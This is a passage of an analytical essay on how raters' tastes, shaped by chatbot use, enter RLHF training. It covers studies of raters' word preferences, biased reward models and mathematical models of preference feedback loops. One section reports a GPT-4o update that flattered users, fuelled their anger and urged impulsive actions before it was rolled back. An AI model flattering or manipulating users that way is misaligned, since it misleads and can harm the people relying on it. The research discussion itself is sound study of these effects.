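The usual objection to Hume's standard of taste is that it is circular, because it identifies good critics by their liking for good works and good works by the approval of good critics. Hume replied that practice and freedom from prejudice are matters of fact, which we can check without first agreeing about the works. That reply is harder to use for chatbot answers, because practice with them might be what prejudiced a reader in their favor. If most other experienced readers have had the same practice, their agreement with that reader is weak evidence that the answers are good.

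John Stuart Mill offered a simpler test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). It counts one pleasure as better than another if all or almost all people who know both prefer it. The teacher knows both kinds of explanation well. If nearly everyone with her experience also chose bullet points, bullet points would pass Mill's test, even though none of them had the preference before they used a chatbot.

But someone who has experienced both may have lost the ability to enjoy one of them. Mill himself wrote that people can lose the capacity for higher pleasures through disuse, and he didn't treat their later choices as evidence against those pleasures. This reasoning lets a defender of paragraphs dismiss any vote for bullet points as a sign of decline, unless we test for decline separately. We could give the teacher a well-written page of connected argument and see whether she can still follow it and explain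 it to a colleague. If she can, her preference for bullet points deserves more weight than if she gives up halfway.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined how preferences arise. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, meaning that people unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. The teacher's chatbot gave her bullet points by default, and she may have come to like them because they were what she got. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by whether the change reverses. If paragraphs became just as easy to get, she would keep choosing bullet points if she had learned that they explain history better, but her old preference should return if she had merely adapted.

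The main objection to Elster is that almost every taste depends on what was available. Most people love the food they grew up with, and that doesn't make the food bad or their enjoyment a mistake. A developer can still run the test by setting the teacher's chatbot to write in good paragraphs for a month and then showing her the same kind of comparison again. If she switched to preferring paragraphs, her earlier votes for bullet points would be poor evidence that bullet points explain the war better, because those votes depended on what the chatbot was giving her at the time. But her new preference could also be an adaptation to what she was being given, so it would remain unclear which of the two tastes the developer should serve.

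## How changed judgements enter training and are amplified

The history teacher's new preference for bullet points can influence later models only if a developer collects it. She might click the thumbs-up under a reply, vote on a public website or take a part-time job rating answers. These routes draw on different people, some of whom have read far more AI writing than others.

### Paid raters

Anthropic's early raters are better documented than most. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic hired workers in the United States for its 2022 research, first through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and later through the freelancing site Upwork. About 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's education. They had little chance to acquire tastes from any chatbot other than the one Anthropic paid them to talk to.

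For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says it works with several companies that engage and manage the workers, whose tasks include choosing between model outputs. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that half of OpenAI's crowd workers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and that many were aged 25 to 34. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton, who was about to start a PhD in literature in December 2024 when he saw an advertisement from Outlier, a company owned by Scale AI, for work training language models.

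Raters' nationality, age and education help a developer judge whose views a model learns. To judge how independent those views are of AI, the developer would also need to know which chatbots each rater uses and for how long. A graduate in their twenties who started rating in late 2024 had probably already used a chatbot.

### Ordinary users and the GPT-4o rollback

The many users who rate a chatbot's replies have all been exposed to the model they are rating. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

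A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how user ratings contributed to a failed update. ChatGPT's training combines weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. In an update to GPT-4o that reached all users on 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by that Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

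OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The small share of users who got the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the user feedback.

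The A/B test was a poor check on the new signal because it measured much the same thing. It relied on users' clicks, their side-by-side choices and how much they used the model. Whatever led users to reward flattery during training would have led them to reward it in the test too.

This is good evidence that users' judgements enter training, and fairly good evidence that they can help change a model's behaviour within a single update. It doesn't show that chatbots had taught anyone to like flattery, which people enjoyed long before 2022. A taste that users acquired slowly would be harder to catch. The expert testers noticed something because the new version differed from what they were used to. If their tastes had drifted with everyone else's, the model might not have felt off to them.

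### Public votes, example answers and edits

On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. These sites exist mainly to rank models, but researchers also train on their data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used examples from Chatbot Arena when they retrained several reward models. People who visit these sites probably use chatbots more than most people do, and some frequent users can recognise a model's style even when its name is hidden.

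Developers also train models to imitate example answers. OpenAI's first contractors wrote these by hand, but OpenAI now describes them as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". Model-written examples pass on a model's habits directly, and human-written ones can pass them on through people, since a contractor who has picked up "rather than" from a chatbot may use it in an example. Imitation mostly teaches a model to use a phrase about as often as the examples do, so it passes habits on without necessarily strengthening them.

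A user's edits can serve as comparisons too. Someone who changes "utilize" to "use" in a chatbot's draft has in effect chosen the second version over the first. Unedited text is harder to interpret. The writers studied by Röttger and colleagues, for example, mostly accepted AI versions of their opinions that sounded more extreme. A developer who counted every unedited draft as approved would be training on many drafts that users didn't care enough to change.

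### Raters who give the task to a model

A rater can also submit a chatbot's judgement instead of their own. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of how often this happens. In June 2023, the researchers paid 44 MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts, a task that is slow for people and easy for ChatGPT. They then used a classifier, trained on older human summaries and new ChatGPT ones, to check the workers' 46 summaries. It labelled between 33% and 46% of them as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. Because the sample was so small, the margins of error range from 20% to 61%.

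More recent figures vary widely between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on MTurk and on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. They counted participants as suspected model users if they admitted using one, or if their copying and pasting suggested that a chatbot had written their answers. This flagged 41 of 49 people on MTurk (84%) but only 4 of 50 on Prolific (8%). The Prolific result is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. An earlier study, cited by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, found a much higher rate on Prolific, where 34% of participants said they had used a model for open-ended questions.

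The MTurk figure may partly reflect other problems. Some people there may have clicked "yes" to the question about AI without reading it, and 41% of the participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

Some machine-written answers reach researchers' datasets. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 38 had used these studies to train machine learning models, and 44 had noticed answers that a model seemed to have written. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

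All these figures concern written answers. A rater comparing two outputs only has to click on one, but reading two long answers takes time, so a rater in a hurry still has a reason to ask a chatbot. In the pilot for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), annotators chose between two AI-generated research plans, and the researchers caught one annotator using a language model. They then added warnings and hidden instructions designed to expose anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot. This case shows that the practice occurs in preference data, but not how common it is.

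### Do raters prefer the models' favourite words?

Juzek and Ward ran the most direct test of whether raters' choices explain the models' vocabulary. They first looked for words that became more common after a model had learned from human preferences. They used two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, a base version that only continues text and an Instruct version whose further training included direct preference optimisation. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest.

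The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the Instruct version 51.4 times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of them were also more common in the Instruct version's text than in the real second halves.

Besides training the Instruct version on preferences, Meta trained it to follow instructions, use software tools and behave safely. Juzek and Ward point out that none of these other kinds of training is known to make a model overuse words. But models can also learn vocabulary from example answers, so comparing the two versions doesn't by itself show that raters were responsible for the overuse.

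They therefore ran an experiment that imitated the work of a rater. First they gave each word a score based on how much more often the Instruct version used it:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{f_{\text{Instruct}}(w) - f_{\text{base}}(w)}{f_{\text{base}}(w)} \times 100$$

Here $f$ is the word's frequency in each version's text, so the score is the percentage increase divided by 1,000. "Underscore" scores 2.8, while a word that became 2% more common scores 0.002. A text's score is the sum of the scores of all its words.

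The Instruct version then wrote 500 short abstracts on each of 50 topics. Juzek and Ward removed any that were too long, too short, or contained notorious AI words such as "realm", which raters might react against. They then took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring remaining abstracts on each topic, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps in score. The two abstracts in each pair were about the same length, but the high-scoring ones averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

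AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries where English is widely used, so the researchers recruited 400 people from such countries through Prolific, 90% of them from Africa. Each participant judged up to 20 pairs of texts, mixed with a few items that checked their attention and English. The researchers excluded 187 people, mostly for failing the attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. In 52.4% of these, the participant chose the text with more model-favoured words.

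This result is uncertain. A share of 52.4% would be clearly different from 50% if all the ratings were independent, but each remaining participant made about 19 choices and there were only 30 pairs of texts, so independence can't be assumed. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. They report a highly significant result, but they tested 52.4% against zero instead of 50%. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 49.3% to 55.5%, so the result is consistent with no preference.

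The preference also depended on the particular words used. Where the higher-scoring text contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 to a text's score, more than the average total for the high-scoring texts, so a word that participants may have disliked carried the most weight in the score.

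Even firm evidence that participants preferred these words would not show where the preference came from. They made their choices well after ChatGPT's release, so they may have learned to like the words from models, but they may also have liked them already. Almost all of the overused words were becoming more common before chatbots, so young raters may prefer newer usage. Juzek and Ward also suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Preference data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be a better test.

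### How a small preference grows

A weak preference among raters can have a much larger effect on the trained model. Since the ideal solution for RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, the odds of version A of an answer over version B become

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

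Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the favoured version by $e^{0.96}$, which is about 2.6. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the multiplier is about 6.8.

Equivalently, the raters' odds were 1.10 to 1, and training raises these odds to the power $1/\beta$, so a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$ has the same effect as multiplying by 1.10 ten times. The table gives the resulting share of answers in the favoured style.

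| Share before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 10% | 11% | 23% | 43% |

Training amplifies the effect of exposure even when exposure accounts for only part of a preference. Suppose raters who had never read a chatbot's answers would have chosen the favoured version 51% of the time, and exposure raised this to 52.4%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the original taste would multiply the odds by about 1.5 and the effect of exposure would multiply them by a further 1.75, so a shift of 1.4 percentage points would contribute more to the model's style than the raters' original taste.

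The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the raters' preference exactly and that training continues until it reaches the ideal solution. A developer may not want to train that far. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real goal, so pursuing it too far can make a model worse. The calculation also assumes that the two versions earn the same reward for everything except their style. The penalty weights are meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

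The 52.4% figure comes from the pairs that differed most, which Juzek and Ward selected, so two ordinary drafts of the same answer would usually differ less. Training also amplifies the uncertainty in this figure. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the interval from 49.3% to 55.5% corresponds to multipliers from about 0.8, which would make the style rarer, to about 9.

But these multipliers are smaller than some of the changes in Llama, whose Instruct version used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base version. Llama's training may have used a weaker penalty, raters may have liked some words more than the experiment suggests, or other parts of the training may have added to the effect. A model trained on preference data may also give a feature more weight than the raters did.

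### When the reward model exaggerates

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this last possibility in separate reward models. They studied five features common in model-written text: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrite the result without it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would apply to both.

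For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. For four of the five features, these people had passed Prolific's test for work on AI tasks, so they probably resembled paid raters. Four reward models then scored the same pairs.

People slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the reward models tended to score them higher. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Lists were an exception, because both people and the reward models strongly favored them.

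The training data suggests how a reward model could come to favour jargon that people don't like. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data behind all four models, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. Answers with technical terms may simply have been more expert or more detailed. But a reward model trained only on the choices can learn to reward the jargon as well, and it will then do so even in answers that contain no expertise.

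Part of the disagreement may come from the test, because the rewritten answers were sometimes absurd. One of the paper's illustrations turns a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis", which even someone who likes an occasional technical term could reject. A majority of three votes is also a noisy measure of people's preferences, so even a perfect reward model would sometimes have disagreed with it.

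General chatbots acting as judges had a different weakness, a preference for flattery. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly divided. A rater who pastes two answers into one of these chatbots and copies its choice is therefore likely to add this preference to the training data, even though most people don't share it.

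Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried counterfactual data augmentation as a remedy. They looked for comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that had lost. They kept the original winner labelled as the better answer, to teach the reward model that adding jargon, for instance, doesn't make a weaker answer better. They then trained the reward models further on these new pairs, together with the examples from Chatbot Arena.

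| Disagreement with the human majority | Change after the remedy |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | down 22.8 points |
| Jargon | down 17.1 points |
| Length | down 3.4 points |
| Flattery | up 3.8 points |
| Lists | up 4.7 points |

Overall disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models did about as well as before on a general test of reward models. But the extra training overcorrected their preferences for lists and flattery, pushing both below the human level. The models had previously favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less.

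The method needs someone to name the feature first. That is easy for jargon but hard for a habit that nobody has noticed, such as the rise of "significant". Success is also judged by present-day raters. If exposure has changed what those raters like, a corrected reward model will only reproduce the changed taste more faithfully.

### Why more raters don't cancel a shared shift

Hiring more raters helps when they make different mistakes, because the mistakes cancel out, but it doesn't correct mistakes they share. Averaging may balance one rater who is too fond of long answers against another who is too fond of short ones, but it won't remove a fondness for bullet points that both developed by using the same chatbot. Anthropic did less filtering of its raters in 2022 than OpenAI had, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for it, according to *Three Models of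 RLHF Annotation* (2026).

Suppose that each rater scores an answer with some error and that the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $r$. The average of $n$ such raters is as reliable as the average of a smaller number of fully independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

The denominator is the same correction used when one participant makes many choices in an experiment, applied here to different people who share an influence.

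| Raters | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 |

If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.1, a thousand or even a million raters are worth only about ten independent ones. The equivalent number of independent raters can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation. A tenth of the variance in the errors comes from a common source, and averaging over a large crowd removes nearly all of the variance except that tenth. Collecting clicks from hundreds of millions of users would therefore not have protected OpenAI from a liking for flattery that many of them shared.

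Raters who copy their choices from a chatbot could easily produce a correlation of this size. Suppose a share $q$ of raters copy from the same chatbot and so make the same mistakes, while everyone else's errors are independent and about as large. Two raters chosen at random both copy with probability $q^2$, which is then the correlation between their errors. If 34% of raters copied, the correlation would be about 0.12, and a thousand raters would provide only as much information as fewer than nine independent ones. If 8% copied, they would provide as much as about 135. The loss would be smaller if raters used different chatbots that made different mistakes, and larger if the raters who didn't copy had also acquired tastes from chatbots.

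A developer may not notice the problem, because a shared influence can make raters agree more often while they become less accurate. If raters each independently pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, any two of them agree on 58% of pairs. Suppose they all then acquire a taste for model-like style, and the better answer is the more model-like one in half of the pairs. They now pick the better answer 90% of the time in that half, but only 40% of the time in the other half. Their accuracy falls to 65%, but any two of them now agree on 67% of pairs.

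The survey by Xu and Malkin compares suspected model users with other respondents, but 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, so this is largely a comparison between two platforms. The suspected users' answers to an open question were more alike, scoring 0.535 on a measure of similarity in meaning, against 0.347 for the others. Only 67% of them correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what they had read, compared with 91% of the others. Their wrong answers probably didn't come from chatbots, since the three that the researchers tried all got the question right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly.

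The arithmetic is a reason to be careful about using agreement to measure quality. OpenAI selected its first raters partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers, which was a sensible way to find careful people in 2022. If most raters and researchers now use the same few chatbots, the same procedure could favour applicants who share the tastes acquired from those chatbots over those who don't.

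## What happens when a model and its raters' tastes change each other

One round of training can turn raters' slight preference for a style into a strong habit in the model. People then read the new model's answers for months before a developer collects the next judgements, so the next round may begin with changed raters as well as a changed model. No study seems to have followed real people through several rounds. Evidence about repeated rounds comes from mathematical models and from simulations that use a formula in place of raters.

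### Repeated selection with a fixed taste

Midjourney, an image generator, answers each request with four images, and the user enlarges a favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only the enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from the images users chose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens if a developer repeatedly trains on users' choices. In each round, the model generates candidates, users with a fixed taste pick favourites, and the next model learns to imitate the picks.

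They assume that users choose by an extended Bradley-Terry rule, under which each of $K$ candidates wins with a probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. The average of $e^r$ then rises in every round:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $t$ counts the rounds and $r_*$ is the highest reward among the original model's outputs. The guaranteed rise is proportional to the variance, so it is largest while the outputs still differ a lot in appeal. In the long run the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, and if several tie, it keeps them all in their original proportions.

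This procedure has the same effect as RLHF, although nobody fits a reward model or runs reinforcement learning. When users choose among very many candidates, one round multiplies each output's probability by $e^r$, where $r$ is the output's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After $t$ rounds the multiplier is $e^{tr}$, which gives the ideal RLHF solution with a penalty weight $\beta$ of $1/t$. For the same rewards, a single RLHF run with $\beta$ at 0.1 therefore moves a model as far as ten rounds of picking favourites.

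Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using an image classifier in place of users. When they rewarded images that the classifier labeled as planes, the model was producing almost nothing but planes within ten rounds. When they instead rewarded any image that the classifier labeled with high confidence, whatever its category, the model's output still became more and more uneven across categories, because the classifier's confidence is higher for some categories than for others. Similarly, a developer who asked raters to reward only clarity could end up with a model whose answers lean toward the subjects that are easiest to explain clearly.

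Mixing in real photographs prevented most of this. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the ten categories stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the real data, but the proof only holds if the ratio of picks to real data is below $1/(K-1)$. With four candidates ($K=4$), as in Midjourney, picks would have to make up less than a quarter of the training data.

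The model never changes its users here, so this is still the loop through data.

### A taste that follows the model

Wei and colleagues add the missing influence. They describe each possible output $x$ by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as how formal or how funny it is, scaled so that the list has length 1 as a vector. All raters share one taste, a vector $w_t$ of length at most 1, and the reward of an output in round $t$ is the product $r_t(x) = w_t \cdot \varphi(x)$. It is high when the output has the features that raters currently like. A rater who sees $K$ outputs picks the one labelled $x_k$ with probability

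$$P(x_k) = \frac{e^{\tau r_t(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\tau r_t(x_j)}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the sharpness of choice. Raters pick almost at random when it is near zero and nearly always pick their favourite when it is high.

The developer then trains the next model on a mixture of these picks and reference data, which comes from a fixed source outside the loop:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + \eta\, c_t(x)$$

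Here $p_{t+1}(x)$ is the share of the new model's output that is $x$, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is its share of the reference data, $c_t(x)$ is its share of the picks, and $\eta$ is the fraction of the training data that comes from picks. The equation assumes that the new model reproduces its training data perfectly.

Finally, the raters' taste moves towards the new model's average output:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,w_t + \alpha\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

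The vector $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$ is the average of the features over the new model's outputs. The drift rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance that taste covers in one round.

### Two styles worked by hand

Suppose a model writes in only two styles. Style A uses headings and bullet points, and style B uses connected paragraphs. Their features are $\varphi(A) = (1, 0)$ and $\varphi(B) = (0, 1)$, so a taste consists of a weight on each style. Raters choose between two answers with a sharpness of 1, the drift rate is 0.2, and the developer uses no reference data. At the start, 80% of answers are in style A, but raters prefer B, with weights of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B.

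A rater who sees one answer in each style picks A with probability $\sigma(0.4 - 0.6)$, or 0.450. But 64% of the time both answers are in style A, and A wins whatever the rater likes. The rater gets a real choice between styles only 32% of the time. A's share of the picks is therefore

$$0.64 + 0.32 \times 0.450 = 0.784$$

The new model writes in style A 78.4% of the time. After raters read its answers, their weight on A rises to $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.784$, or about 0.48, so they still slightly prefer B. In the next round, A's share falls to 78.0%, but the weight on A reaches 0.54. Raters now prefer A, and its share starts to grow.

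| Round | A's share of answers | Weight on A | Weight on B | A's share if taste never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 78.4% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 76.7% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 74.9% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 71.1% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 60.1% |

The raters came to prefer A, which was common, before their choices could remove it. If their taste had stayed fixed, they would have pushed A below half by round 15 and eventually eliminated it.

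The outcome also depends on where the model starts. If the same raters had started with a model that used style A 60% of the time, A would still have won, though narrowly. At 55%, B would have won. In either case, a developer who looked only at the final round would see the model's style fully match the raters' tastes, and could not tell whether the raters had got the style they originally wanted.

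All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured how fast readers' tastes drift towards a chatbot's style, and the result depends heavily on that rate. If tastes drifted slowly enough, the raters would remove A in time.

### Many end states or one

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the model's output stops changing only when everything it still produces has the same reward. Every possible output $x$ therefore has an end state in which the model produces only $x$ and the raters' taste equals $\varphi(x)$. In the example, these end states are all A and all B. An even split with equal weights also stays unchanged, but only until either style gains the slightest advantage.

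They also prove that a model close enough to one of these end states will reach it. The conditions are

$$1 - p_0(x) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert w_0 - \varphi(x)\rVert \le \frac{\gamma}{4}$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest reward advantage that $x$ has over any rival once raters have fully adopted its features, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that depends on $\gamma$, $K$ and $\tau$. The share of everything else then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. This is lock-in, but the theorem covers only the last part of the journey. In the two-style example, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is below 0.047, so A would need more than 95% of the output before the theorem applied, and the raters' taste would already have to be close to pure A.

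In their introduction, Wei and colleagues claim more broadly that any output raters even slightly prefer eventually dominates. The worked example contradicts this, because raters preferred B at the start and B still disappeared. An output that the model produces more often at the start can come to dominate even if raters initially prefer another.

Lock-in also leaves more variety than "nothing but $x$" suggests, because raters' choices can't distinguish between two answers with the same features. If raters' taste concerned only layout, a model could lock in on bullet points and still write about any subject.

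With reference data, all starting points lead to the same end state if

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2 + e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

The number $L_p$ limits how much a change in the model's output can alter the next picks, and $L_w$ limits how much a change in taste can alter them. When the inequality holds, any two versions of the system grow more alike every round, so they end in the same state.

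This condition is sufficient but extremely cautious. At a sharpness of 1, $L_p + 2L_w$ is about 357, so raters' picks could make up at most 0.28% of the training data. In the two-style example we can find the true limit. Suppose that half of the reference data is in each style, and write A's share in the end state as $\tfrac12 + x$. Taste has caught up with the output by then, so the weights differ by $2x$, and the retraining equation becomes

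$$\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\,x = \left(\tfrac14 - x^2\right)\tanh x$$

For any $x$ above zero, the right side is less than $x/4$. If $(1-\eta)/\eta$ is at least $1/4$, the only solution is $x = 0$, an even split. This is the case when reference data makes up at least 20% of the training data, far less than the 99.7% that the theorem requires. With 10% reference data, there are again two stable end states, with one style or the other at about 87%.

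### Real generators with simulated raters

Wei and colleagues also ran the loop with working image and text models, but they simulated the raters instead of using people. A program scored each output with a classifier, selected outputs by the choice rule and updated the raters' taste by the drift formula.

In the main experiment, an image model generated 10,000 pictures per round, and the program picked 5,000 for retraining. Without real photographs in the training data, planes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds when the initial taste was for planes, and cats took over when it was for cats. With half the training data from real photographs, planes levelled off at about half of the output. With 90% from real photographs, both runs stayed close to an even mix of all ten categories.

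A second kind of image model changed more slowly and reached about 59% planes after ten rounds. For text, Wei and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, with news on four topics. With a preference for sport, sports news rose above 90% of the output in ten rounds. Reference data limited this, but less neatly than with images, because GPT-2 didn't produce an even mix of topics even when trained only on reference data.

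These runs provide little evidence about drifting taste, because the drift rate was only 0.01 and about 82% of the original taste remained after 20 rounds. The simulated raters wanted planes from the start and got them, much as they would have if their taste had been fixed, as in the work of Ferbach and colleagues.

When Wei and colleagues raised the drift rate to 0.3, planes took over more slowly. The model's first pictures were an even mix, so the raters' taste drifted towards variety and their choices became less one-sided. The drift pulled taste back towards planes only once planes had become common. Drift moves taste towards whatever is already common, whether that is bullet points or variety. None of the reported image runs started by pairing a model that overproduces planes with raters who want cats, which would be closer to the worked example.

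The simulated choices were also far more decisive than human ones. At the sharpness of 5 used in the main runs, a rater with a pure taste for planes would pick a plane over a cat about 99% of the time. OpenAI's raters often disagreed, and Juzek and Ward found that people preferred model-favoured words only slightly more than half the time. At a sharpness of 1, the image model's categories stayed close to balanced for all 20 rounds. But Wei and colleagues didn't include RLHF, which can give even a weak preference a large effect.

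### Raters who disagree

Assuming that everyone has the same taste is a large simplification. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied a loop with two parties whose tastes are fixed but can differ. A company selects which outputs its model should learn from, and the public then selects which of the released model's outputs to share. The shared outputs go back into the pool of data.

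If both parties have the same favourites, all other outputs vanish. If they share only some favourites, only those survive, so the model loses outputs that one party loved and the other merely tolerated. If they share none, the company's favourites survive because the company selects first, and the public can only choose among them.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the favourites differ, such a loop can't keep the outputs that only one party loves, give both parties equal influence and lead to the same result from every starting point all at once. So disagreement among raters doesn't guarantee variety. But the proofs rely on the assumption that outputs from the loop eventually vastly outnumber the original data, which a developer can prevent by continuing to add reference data.

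Wei and colleagues sketch a version with several groups of raters, each with its own drifting taste, and leave open whether the groups would converge. Their equations imply that groups drifting at the same rate would. Each group moves towards the same average output, so the difference between any two groups is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ every round. At a drift rate of $\alpha = 0.2$, 89% of the difference is gone after ten rounds. But this assumes that everyone reads the same output. Lawyers and teenagers who use the same chatbot may get very different answers from it, and their tastes could then stay apart or move further apart.

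### Raters who tire of a style

In the basic model, raters' taste can only move towards the AI's output. Wei and colleagues discuss two alternatives. In one, the response levels off when the gap between taste and output is large. In the other, its speed depends on how well the output already matches the raters' taste. Taste still moves towards the output in both, and neither allows for boredom, such as the falling engagement with warm chatbots over four weeks, or for backlash, such as the one that made researchers avoid "delve".

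The direction of drift matters more than these refinements, because it determines whether the two-style example ends in lock-in or balance. If raters drift towards whichever style is scarcer, at the same rate as before, A's share falls from 80% to about 44% and then swings back towards an even split, without any reference data.

Real raters probably do some of each. They may tire of a showy word while growing used to a layout they hardly notice. A model could then keep changing its vocabulary but settle on one structure. To find out, researchers would have to measure drift separately for each feature and test each person at more than one new level of exposure, since liking can rise at first and fall later.

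### Reference data that changes too

These models are stable mainly because of the reference data, so their assumption that it stays fixed matters. If a developer collects fresh human writing every year, the reference data changes when writers pick up habits from AI. Suppose that in the two-style example, half of the training data is reference data, and 80% of that reference data is now in style A. The system still has a single end state, but about 84% of the output in that state is in style A, even though the raters initially preferred B.

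In the extreme case, the reference data matches the model's current style. Mixing it in then slows the loop, but the loop can still end with one style taking over. Reference data anchors the loop only to the extent that it stays different from what the loop produces.

The frozen copy of the model used in RLHF has a similar role, and it too can change. If each year's model starts from last year's finished one, the penalty for diverging from the frozen copy limits the change in any one year but not the total change over ten years.

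*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated attackers who chose outputs that users would not want. Adding real images moved the model's output back towards the real data, but a limited number of them was not enough to undo the attack.

Good reference data is expensive, so Wei and colleagues propose a way to choose it. The developer sets a minimum for each feature to protect, and a program searches for the cheapest mixture that should keep every feature above its minimum. In a test with invented collection costs, raters preferred planes, and the goal was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the pictures. The chosen mixture did this when it made up a third of the data. An even mixture of all categories failed when it made up half the data. It succeeded at 80%, but then cost about one and a half times as much as the chosen mixture.

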